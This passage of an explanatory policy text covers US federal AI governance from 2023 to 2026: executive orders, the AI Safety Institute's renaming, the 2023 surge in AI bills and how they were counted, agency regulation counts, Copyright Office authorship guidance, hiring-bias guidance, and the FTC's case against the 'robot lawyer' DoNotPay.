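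The fourth result was an office, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced it on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. Biden's order did not name the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. But Congress had not established it by statute either, so the Commerce Secretary could change it. On June 3, 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticized the use of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security.

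Besides renaming the institute, the department dropped "safety" as the organizing idea and put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on risks from foreign AI. But the center kept much of the institute's technical work. It remained the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and its tasks included evaluating whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. These were among the dangers Biden had listed in section 4.2.

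### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the administration released the plan that Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179. The government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. The plan recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies. It is a policy document and does not create legal duties for companies or the public.

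Much of the plan is about removing obstacles to AI development and building data centers and power supplies, but one part deals with courts. The administration warned that people could use deepfakes, realistic AI-generated recordings or images, as false evidence against either side in a case. It recommended that NIST consider turning an existing program for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline, with a voluntary benchmark for forensic tools. It also recommended that the Justice Department advise agencies to explore a standard for deepfake evidence in their hearings. The standard would be modeled on a draft that a federal judicial committee was considering.

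On the courts' own rules of evidence, the administration recommended only that the Justice Department comment on any proposals about deepfakes. The department has to persuade the judges' committee like other commenters. The plan still addressed false evidence more directly than Biden's order, whose provisions on AI-generated content mainly concerned the government's own publications.

The administration also recommended a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier AI investigations and orders, to change or set aside any that unduly burdened innovation. This could affect companies that sell legal software to consumers. In December 2025 the Commission cited the plan when it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. That case did not involve legal advice, but the Commission is the main federal check on exaggerated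 claims about legal chatbots, so people who use them are affected by whether it brings cases over such claims and keeps its orders in place.

The White House issued further orders after the plan, including one in December 2025 against state AI laws. None restored the reporting requirement in section 4.2.

### Two orders in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Politico had published a nearly identical draft on May 22, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Much of the order is about defending computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to prioritize protecting military and civilian networks, and the Treasury Secretary had to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

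Section 3 deals with the most capable AI models. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An official has since said the framework is final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

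In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) presented the order as a major change for an administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI. It is a change, since the government now seeks to examine powerful models before their release, but the administration did not return to Biden's approach, as the table shows.

| | Biden's section 4.2 (2023) | Trump's section 3 (2026) |
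|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Initially, those above a public threshold of training computation | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Which dangers define the category? | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, among others | Cyberattacks |
| What does the government receive? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |

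The 2026 order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's report, though a developer can refuse them access. A company could tell for itself whether it had crossed Biden's computing threshold, but it may need to ask the government whether a model meets the 2026 order's classified one. The 2026 definition also excludes a model that is unusually good at helping someone design a biological weapon but not at hacking.

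Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under that section, but Congress could still require a license by statute. Biden's order had not required permission either, so this provision does not reverse anything in it.

Section 4 is the provision closest to criminal justice. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI during such a break-in to commit another crime. The section names existing federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. An executive order cannot create a new crime, so this one affects which cases prosecutors pursue first. Using an AI agent to break into a law firm's network and steal client files would be a priority case. Cloning a lawyer's voice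 to persuade a client by phone to send money could lead to a wire fraud charge, but it would not be a priority under the order unless it also involved illegal access to a computer. Section 4 does not address how police and prosecutors themselves use AI.

Trump signed another AI order, Executive Order 14434, on September 29, 2026. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, and earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them. The order therefore did not change any duties under existing law. Most AI researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every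 field, so a federal document about "SI" may concern ordinary software.

The order could have more effect later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Congress would have to pass a bill to put it into statute, where a broader or narrower definition could change which systems existing laws cover. Meanwhile, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported on December 6 that some agencies were still using "AI".

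### The arguments for and against revocation

Republicans had promised the revocation well before Trump took office. In their 2024 platform, they accused Biden's order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump similarly called in Executive Order 14179 for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet about the June order, the White House described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". The revocation ended the dispute over section 4.2 and the Defense Production Act without a court case.

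Most of the order's tasks fell to agencies, and its one direct demand on developers applied to very few companies and did not delay any release. Its text therefore gives little support to the claim that it was already holding back American AI. The critics had a better argument about what the order might have led to. The Commerce Department was preparing to make reporting permanent, and agencies could have turned principles and voluntary guidelines into binding rules wherever Congress had given them the power, so a company planning its next model could reasonably worry.

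The complaint about ideology was partly a disagreement about goals. Biden had told agencies to advance "equity and civil rights" in their AI policies. Existing law already banned many kinds of discrimination, with or without a computer, so for some of the order's civil rights tasks, agencies only had to explain or enforce duties that employers and landlords already had. Equity as Biden used the term went beyond what the law required, and a new President was free to drop it. But Biden did not order private developers to make their chatbots express particular political views.

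The main argument for keeping the order was that nothing was in place to replace it. Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, so when Trump revoked the order, the government lost mandatory reports on the most powerful models. The revocation also ended White House pressure on agencies to address unfair uses of AI in employment, housing and public benefits.

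Outsiders could not check what the reports contained or whether officials used them, so it is hard to tell how much information the government lost. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies signed in August 2024, did not depend on section 4.2. But the agreements were voluntary, so either company could stop testing if the results became inconvenient.

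The June 2026 order strengthens the argument that the government needs some early view of powerful models, since Trump's officials now want one. It also suggests that the administration objected less to government testing than to making companies take part. The order does not replace Biden's civil rights tasks, such as the plan to encourage notice and human appeals when states use automated systems to decide on benefits. States that had already adopted those safeguards could keep them, but no presidential order still required the federal government to promote them.

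## The rise in federal AI bills in 2023

Members of Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order like Biden's, but only one of the bills became law, a passage rate of about 0.6 percent. State legislatures passed 38 of the 150 AI-related bills that the same researchers counted, or about a quarter.

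### How the bills were counted

The Stanford researchers searched the full text of legislation for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so they counted bills that only list AI among other technologies as well as bills entirely about AI. One earlier spending act in their data mentions AI mainly as a field in which agencies might consider training workers. They grade enacted laws as having low, medium or high relevance to AI, but the figure of 181 includes bills regardless of their relevance.

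For the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an analyst searched for bills containing "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "facial recognition" and read the results to see how many were really about AI. By late June 2023 the search had found 94 bills, none enacted. Only 22 were mainly about AI, and another 18 had at least one provision on it. Some of these were duplicates, since members often introduce the same bill in the House and the Senate. If the same share held for Stanford's 181 bills, about 42 would have been mainly about AI, though this estimate is rough because the two searches used different terms.

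The law firm Mintz (2023) was similarly selective. It found more than 100 bills mentioning AI by September, but its public tracker lists only those that primarily concern AI regulation or would create significant AI policies or programs.

The single law was almost certainly the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024. Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023) called it Congress's only successful effort that year to make new AI policy, and Biden signed it on December 22, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions*. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, so members who cannot get a vote on their own bills try to attach them to this one, which Akin's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023) calls "must-pass." Among other things, the 2024 act directed the Defense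 Department to pay outside researchers for finding flaws in AI models and to hold a prize competition for technology that detects and labels AI-generated media. It set no AI rules for courts or police departments.

Large acts of this kind distort the count. If ten members each introduce a short AI bill and negotiators copy all ten into the defense act, a keyword search finds eleven bills and one law, a passage rate of 9 percent, even though all ten proposals are now in force. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledged this problem and also lowered the 2023 figure from 181 to 171. A change of method can matter even more. The 2025 edition counted 27 AI-related US laws from 2016 through 2024, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a different database, counted 25 through 2025.

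The passage rate for a single year is also misleading, because a bill introduced in 2023 could still pass until the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. In the revised figures, members proposed 392 AI-related bills over the two years and passed five, or 1.3 percent. This low rate was not unusual, since fewer than 300 of the well over 10,000 bills introduced in that Congress became law.

### Four ways to govern AI

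In November 2023 the New England Council, a business association, described the bills in its *AI Research Report* as a "comprehensive legislative agenda". IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, called them "a scattered approach" in *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023). The second description is more accurate. No committee or party leader had planned the bills as a set, and many were small. One would have trained federal managers in AI, and another would have required the tax authorities to use AI to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The more ambitious proposals differed on whether Congress knew enough yet to regulate AI.

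Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the National AI Commission Act in June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and others. The bill would have created a 20-member commission, half chosen by each party, to review how the government regulated AI and recommend a risk-based framework. The commission would have delivered its main report about a year after it began work. Congress had used this approach before, when it put recommendations from an earlier commission on AI and national security into its defense acts. Because the commission could only make recommendations, the bill would not have given defendants new rights or police departments new duties unless Congress passed a second law.

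The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require large companies to carry out impact assessments of automated systems used in "critical decisions" about people's lives. A company would have had to test how well its system worked, check whether it worked worse for some groups, try to reduce any harm it found, and send the Commission a summary every year. The bill's lead sponsors were Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats.

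The bill's list of critical decisions covered access to legal services, including private arbitration and mediation. A large arbitration company that used AI to help decide disputes would probably have had to assess its software, which would have given customers bound by its decisions some assurance that someone had tested it. The bill applied only to businesses under the Commission's jurisdiction, so it would not have placed any requirements on courts or helped a defendant whose bail depended on a risk score. The law firm Steptoe rated the bill's chances as "Not Likely".

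Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The bill would have let people sue by removing that protection for claims based on generative AI. It would not have created a new right to compensation, so a person harmed by a chatbot's false statement would still have had to prove defamation, negligence or some other existing claim.

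The bill may not have been needed, because Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects a company from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot generates its own text. In 2023 a radio host, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT made up a lawsuit accusing him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary defamation law, so removing Section 230 immunity would not have changed the outcome. The bill might still have spared other plaintiffs from arguing over what Section 230 covers. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

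Hawley and Blumenthal's most far-reaching proposal was a one-page framework, rather than a bill, published in September 2023. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to get a license from an independent oversight body. The body could have audited these companies, and people harmed by AI could have sued them. A company selling facial recognition to police might therefore have needed a license, but the framework did not specify the obligations of police departments using the product.

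The main argument for licensing is that a regulator can examine a system before it hurts anybody, as happens with new medicines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Blumenthal's subcommittee in May that he supported the idea. Critics replied that established companies could afford a licensing process more easily than new competitors or people who release models for free. They also doubted that an agency could judge the safety of a model with thousands of possible uses. The framework left these problems unresolved, since it did not set a threshold, test or penalty.

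### The Senate's closed meetings

Senate leaders did not choose among these proposals in 2023. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, instead organized nine "AI Insight Forums" with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senators met company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates between September and December. Guests at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Schumer reported that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI.

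Later forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, long-term risks, and national security. Schumer argued that AI cut across the responsibilities of many committees and that senators needed to learn about it quickly. The forums were closed to the public, and senators at the first one could not question the guests directly. Hawley objected to letting the largest technology companies advise Congress in private. But much of the discussion that year took place in public at ordinary hearings. Stanford HAI counted 131 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2023, up from 18 in 2022.

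In May 2024, the four organizers published a "roadmap" that identified areas of agreement and asked the Senate's committees to write bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The House appointed its own task force of 24 members, which produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024, with less than a month of the Congress left. The task force advised lawmakers to proceed in small steps and let each sector's existing regulators handle AI in that sector. Neither document was binding on committees. At the first forum, the guests had agreed in a unanimous show of hands that government should have a role, but they had not agreed on what that role should be.

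### Bills for police, courts and agencies

A few bills would have directly affected legal settings. The strictest was the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and other Democrats introduced in March 2023. It would have barred federal agencies, including the FBI, from using facial recognition and similar surveillance until Congress passed a law expressly allowing it. To reach local police, the bill would also have withheld certain federal policing grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits.

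Under Markey's bill, federal agents who ran an unauthorized facial recognition search could not have used the result against a defendant in court, and the person they searched for could have sued. A county police department would have had to choose between the software and its federal grant, and one that received little federal money might well have kept the software.

Lieu's Facial Recognition Act, introduced in October 2023, would have set conditions on police use of the technology. Officers would generally have needed a warrant based on probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony, with exceptions such as emergencies. A match alone could not have justified an arrest or a search, and police would have had to notify anyone who had been the subject of a search.

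Lieu's bill would have barred police from using software to match a shoplifter's face in store camera footage to a driver's license photo, because shoplifting is not a violent felony. For an armed robbery, police could have run the search with a warrant, but they would have needed other evidence, such as a witness or phone records, before arresting anyone it identified. That person would also have learned about the search and could have challenged it.

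Supporters of both bills argued that facial recognition makes mistakes that put innocent people in jail, and that it lets the government track people at protests. Police organizations reply that a match is often the only lead in a case and that officers are supposed to investigate it before they act. Lieu's bill addressed this argument better than Markey's because it would have legally required officers to find other evidence while still letting them use the technology for serious crimes. But it would also have ended the use of facial recognition in many theft and fraud investigations, where a camera image may be all the police have.

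The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act dealt with software that analyzes evidence, such as programs that estimate whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixed sample. Developers sometimes refuse to show defense lawyers how a program works because the code is a trade secret. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, proposed the bill in 2019. He reintroduced it with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania in February 2024, during the 118th Congress, so it was not one of the 181 bills of 2023.

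Takano's bill would have prevented anyone in a federal criminal case from using trade secrecy to withhold relevant evidence from the defendant. The defense would have received the software and its source code, and could have hired an expert to look for errors. NIST would have written testing standards and run a testing program, and federal investigators would have had to use software tested under it. Judges would have had independent test results instead of relying mainly on the developer's own studies. Developers object that disclosure could help competitors, but courts routinely order lawyers and experts to keep trade secrets confidential. The bill's larger weakness was that it covered only federal cases, while states prosecute most crimes in their own courts.

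The Transparent Automated Governance Act, from Democratic Senator Gary Peters of Michigan and two Republicans, was the closest proposal for agency decisions. It would have required agencies to tell people when an automated system was used in an important decision about them and to give them a way to appeal to a human. People refused a federal benefit would have had a statutory right to roughly the same protections that Biden's order only encouraged state benefit programs to provide. A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it.

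Members of Congress also tried to influence the executive branch without legislation. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) described a letter in which Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will occur or who will commit them, unless the systems were shown to be accurate and non-discriminatory. Sharma found that the subject divided Congress. The letter was not legally binding on the department or police forces.

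### What happened after the Congress ended

All of these bills expired in January 2025, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. A sponsor who wants to try again has to introduce a new bill, which starts over in committee. Most of the AI bills had never left committee.

Divided control of Congress was part of the reason. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties, and it usually also needed 60 Senate votes to end debate. The police bills named here had mainly Democratic sponsors. The parties also disagreed about whether AI needed new rules and whether federal rules should override state ones. Congressional leaders spent the autumn of 2023 on forums and most of 2024 on recommendations, which left little time to write a large bill. These factors do not fully explain why the smaller, bipartisan bills failed. Those bills also had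 to compete with other business for floor time, and most were not attached to must-pass legislation.

In 2025, Wyden and Clarke reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and members of both parties revived the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power and data. Hawley and Blumenthal also turned part of their licensing framework into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) included a new proposal to require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. As of February 2026, that bill had been introduced but had not advanced.

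The laws Congress did pass were narrower. In 2024 it included AI in an aviation act, to improve airport safety, and in a law on detecting fentanyl. The AI sections of the next defense act, passed that December, mostly set up pilot programs and did not substantially regulate the technology, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). Mintz also called them the first AI provisions the 118th Congress had passed, which overlooks the previous year's defense act. Trump signed another defense act with AI provisions on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA AI Provisions*.

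The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, has had a more direct effect on the public and on criminal law. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Offenders can face up to two years in prison if the images are of an adult. Websites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not. The act does not regulate how the police or the courts use AI.

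The Policy Circle's *What Congress Is Doing on AI and Why It Matters* describes lawmakers as still debating how to govern AI. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI law, nor one that limits police use of facial recognition or gives defendants access to forensic software.

### Agenda or display

One view is that the 2023 surge was mostly for show. Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress little effort and lets them issue a press release on a subject voters are reading about. Stanford HAI's suggestion that the increase probably reflected public awareness of tools such as ChatGPT fits this view, as does the small share of bills that were mainly about AI. Sponsors of the strictest bills must also have known that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass them.

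The other view is that failed bills can still lead to laws. Drafting makes sponsors decide who must do what, and it gives them a text to use when an opportunity comes. The best evidence is the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not. The two senators reintroduced it in January 2025, and it became law four months later. Other governments can also adopt a failed bill's ideas. Colorado, for example, required impact assessments for some AI systems in a 2024 law.

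Both views are right about different bills. The Take It Down Act dealt with a specific harm that both parties wanted to punish, and it imposed no requirements on police departments or courts. The bills that would have limited the government's own use of AI lacked these advantages. They also owed little to the surge. Lawmakers had proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2020, and the bills on forensic software and algorithmic impact assessments date from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Congress's attention to AI in 2023 did not bring them much closer to passing. Wyden and Clarke have introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in four successive Congresses, and neither chamber has voted on it.

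## The rise in federal AI regulations and agency guidance in 2023

Congress passed only one AI-related bill in 2023, but federal bodies published 25 AI-related regulations, up from 16 in 2022. The 56.3 percent increase, often cited in writing on AI policy, comes from Stanford HAI, whose researchers use "regulation" much more broadly than lawyers do. More than half of the 25 documents mention AI only in passing, and some impose no duties on anyone outside the government.

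### How researchers counted the regulations

The researchers searched the Federal Register for "artificial intelligence", as they had done with bills. Two people then graded each document's relevance to AI, and a third settled any disagreements. A high-relevance document is entirely about AI or related issues. A medium-relevance document includes meaningful discussion of AI but also covers other subjects, such as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on how public companies disclose cyberattacks.

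| Relevance to AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 14 |
| Medium | 5 | 7 |
| High | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 25 |

Excluding documents that mention AI only in passing, the increase is larger, from five to 11, so federal officials were paying more attention to AI. But the numbers are small enough that three fewer documents in 2023 would have cut the overall increase from 56.3 percent to 37.5 percent. The total had already reached 16 in 2020 before falling to 12 in 2021, so the increase over the three years from 2020 to 2023 was also 56.3 percent.

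The 25 documents also differ widely in legal force. Five came from the Executive Office of the President, almost certainly including Biden's AI order, and another was a policy statement from the Copyright Office. The researchers said they included only binding documents in a similar count for the European Union, but they described no such limit for the United States. The total therefore does not show how many of the 25 imposed a new legal duty on companies or private citizens.

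Stanford HAI also reported that the number of agencies issuing AI-related regulations rose from 17 to 21. This count includes some departments and their bureaus as separate agencies. In the 2023 breakdown, the Commerce Department has five regulations and its Bureau of Industry and Security has four, but one document can count toward both totals.

### High totals during deregulation

The total rose to 59 in 2024, when a record 42 agencies contributed, according to Stanford HAI. It was 58 in 2025, so it barely changed when Trump succeeded Biden.

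Stanford HAI attributed 28 of the 58 regulations in 2025 to the Executive Office of the President, compared with five in 2023. The 28 include Executive Order 14179, in which Trump told officials to look for Biden-era AI policies to undo, and the December 2025 order against state AI laws. Each of these orders added to the count of AI regulations, although Trump wanted fewer AI rules. The order that revoked Biden's also contains the words "artificial intelligence" because it lists the revoked order by its title.

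The researchers also do not subtract a regulation when an agency repeals it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, but it is still one of the examples for 2025. The 2024 examples include a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular on employers' use of algorithmic scores, which the bureau also withdrew in May 2025. If an agency issued ten AI rules one year and repealed them in ten separate documents the next, the count would be ten for each year, although no rules would be left.

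The totals may soon become harder to compare because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Unless the search includes the new term, the count could fall sharply without any change in the rules.

### Whether the figure shows tighter rules for legal AI

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) cites the 56.3 percent increase in 2023 as background, describing it as "a sharp rise in AI regulations," and calls Biden's order the most important national one. Because the chapter is about AI for lawyers and judges, readers could easily conclude that the rules for legal work were getting stricter.

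The best support for that reading is that federal documents about AI became more restrictive in the same data. The researchers labeled ten of the 11 documents of medium or high relevance as restricting AI and three as expanding the country's capacity to use it, so at least two received both labels. In 2020 they had found one restrictive document and four expansive ones.

Few of those restrictions seem to have concerned legal settings. Stanford HAI assigned each of the 11 documents a main subject. The most common was foreign trade and international finance, with three documents, and none was mainly about crime and law enforcement. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) do not appear in the breakdown by agency. The search was also bound to miss many of the rules that matter most to lawyers, such as judges' 2023 orders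 requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI, because state bars and individual judges do not publish their rules in the Federal Register.

Corbo's chapter also compares Biden's order with the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems that help judges research and interpret the law as high-risk. The Act is a single law, but it deals directly with AI in courtrooms, which Biden's order did not regulate. The number of documents a government issues is therefore a poor guide to how strictly it regulates legal AI.

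### Copyright in AI-generated work

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), one of the year's four highly relevant documents, addresses who can own what an AI system produces. It took effect on March 16, more than seven months before Biden's order. The Federal Register classifies it as a "Rule", although the office called it a "statement of policy", meaning an explanation of how it would handle applications.

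The Copyright Office registers only works with human authors. It told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to exclude it from their claim. In *Copyright Registration for Works Containing AI-Generated Material*, Stein and Mitchell advised copyright owners to study this procedure. The office reasoned that "users do not exercise ultimate creative control" over how AI systems interpret prompts, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official* (2023). It compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist.

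Shortly before, the office had applied this reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures. It limited the registration to the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, leaving the individual pictures unprotected.

The same approach applies to legal writing. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for a guide to tenants' rights and publishes it unchanged, the Copyright Office would not register it, and a competitor could probably copy it freely. If the lawyer rewrites half the chapters and chooses the chapter order, a registration could cover the rewritten chapters and the arrangement.

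Judges do not have to accept the guidance, but applicants have good reason to follow it. Owners of American works generally have to apply for registration before they can sue for infringement, and an applicant who conceals AI-generated material risks losing the registration.

Courts have since upheld the requirement of a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who also lost the case for AI inventors, tried to register a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the author. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and on March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. The Court gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026).

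Lawyers disagree about what the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal means. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concluded that it "essentially applies this principle nationwide". Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) more cautiously noted that the Court can still consider the question in another case. Morgan Lewis has the better legal argument, since a refusal to hear an appeal sets no precedent and appeals courts elsewhere can disagree with the one in Washington. The difference matters less in practice because one office handles registrations for the whole country.

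Thaler's case did not settle how much a person has to contribute to a work made with AI to count as its author. Thaler had named the machine as the author and gave up the argument that he was the author himself, so the appeals court did not need to decide whether detailed prompts or heavy editing would have been enough. Those questions matter more to most people who write with AI, including lawyers, because they rarely want to name the software as the author.

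### Old laws applied to new software

Federal agencies had few statutes written for AI, so in 2023 several relied on laws against discrimination and deception, most of which were decades old.

On April 25, 2023, officials from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC issued a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems. They wrote that existing laws apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. They warned that a system can discriminate because its training data is unrepresentative, because nobody can see how it reaches its results, or because its designers misunderstood how people would use it.

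The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already told lenders that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse them from giving rejected applicants specific reasons. Its 2023 joint statement with other federal agencies warned companies that they could not defend themselves by blaming an automated system, but it did not expand the lenders' duty or create new ones.

The following month, the EEOC published guidance on hiring software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can prohibit a selection method that screens out one racial group or sex much more often than another, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the method by showing that it is job-related and necessary. The EEOC explained that this rule also applies to software, and that an employer may be liable even if an outside company designed the tool.

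The EEOC suggested the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978, as a first check. In its example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm. The algorithm advances 48 of the white applicants (60 percent) and 12 of the Black applicants (30 percent). The rate for Black applicants is half the rate for white applicants, which is below four-fifths, so the employer should look more closely at the test. The EEOC cautioned that passing this check does not prove a tool is lawful.

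The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, soon after Trump took office. Title VII did not change, so a law firm that screens job applicants with software can still break the law if the software rejects too many members of one group without a good reason. But the firm is less likely to face a federal investigation. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent, and that September the EEOC moved to close its remaining such complaints. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits.

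The joint statement and the hiring guidance do not appear to be among Stanford HAI's 25 regulations, since its list of agencies includes neither the FTC nor the EEOC. Companies could still learn more from these two documents about how the government would treat their software than from a passing mention of AI in an unrelated rule.

### The "robot lawyer" case

The FTC later used the same approach against DoNotPay, which sold the public a chatbot subscription, at one point for $36 every two months. The company promised that the chatbot would draft contracts and demand letters, challenge parking tickets and prepare small claims lawsuits. It advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could "sue anyone". Its website also displayed a glowing quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times*. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the quotation came from a high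 school student's opinion piece on a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their writing.

The FTC alleged that the service did not work like a lawyer. For example, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase. If the customer typed further questions or concerns, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply about saving personal details. The service produced a half-page letter that repeated the phrase, demanded money and warned that a court case could be expensive. A human lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, because a customer who waits too long can lose the right to sue.

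DoNotPay also said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it could not. Some of the documents DoNotPay advertised, including residential leases, were unavailable at times. The service used OpenAI's ChatGPT and other software, none of which had been trained on a comprehensive, up-to-date collection of American law. Employees had not tested most of the legal features for accuracy, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so.

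In September 2024, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with DoNotPay alongside four other AI cases. Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024) quoted FTC chair Lina Khan as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The FTC brought the DoNotPay case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned deceptive business practices since 1938. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC, the commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025 after receiving five public comments.

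DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, about a year's fees from 900 subscribers at $36 every two months. It also had to email notice of the settlement to customers who had joined between 2021 and 2023. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts. The same standard applies if DoNotPay claims to match an accountant, a doctor or another professional. The order is due to last 20 years, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance.

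The DoNotPay case is the closest the federal government has come to regulating consumer legal AI. Biden's order did not assign any agency to protect buyers of legal software, and Congress has not passed a law on legal chatbots. In this case, the FTC compared what a legal chatbot did for its customers with its advertising and set a standard of proof for future claims. A company that tests its chatbot with experienced lawyers before calling it a replacement for a lawyer would be in a much stronger position if the FTC investigated.

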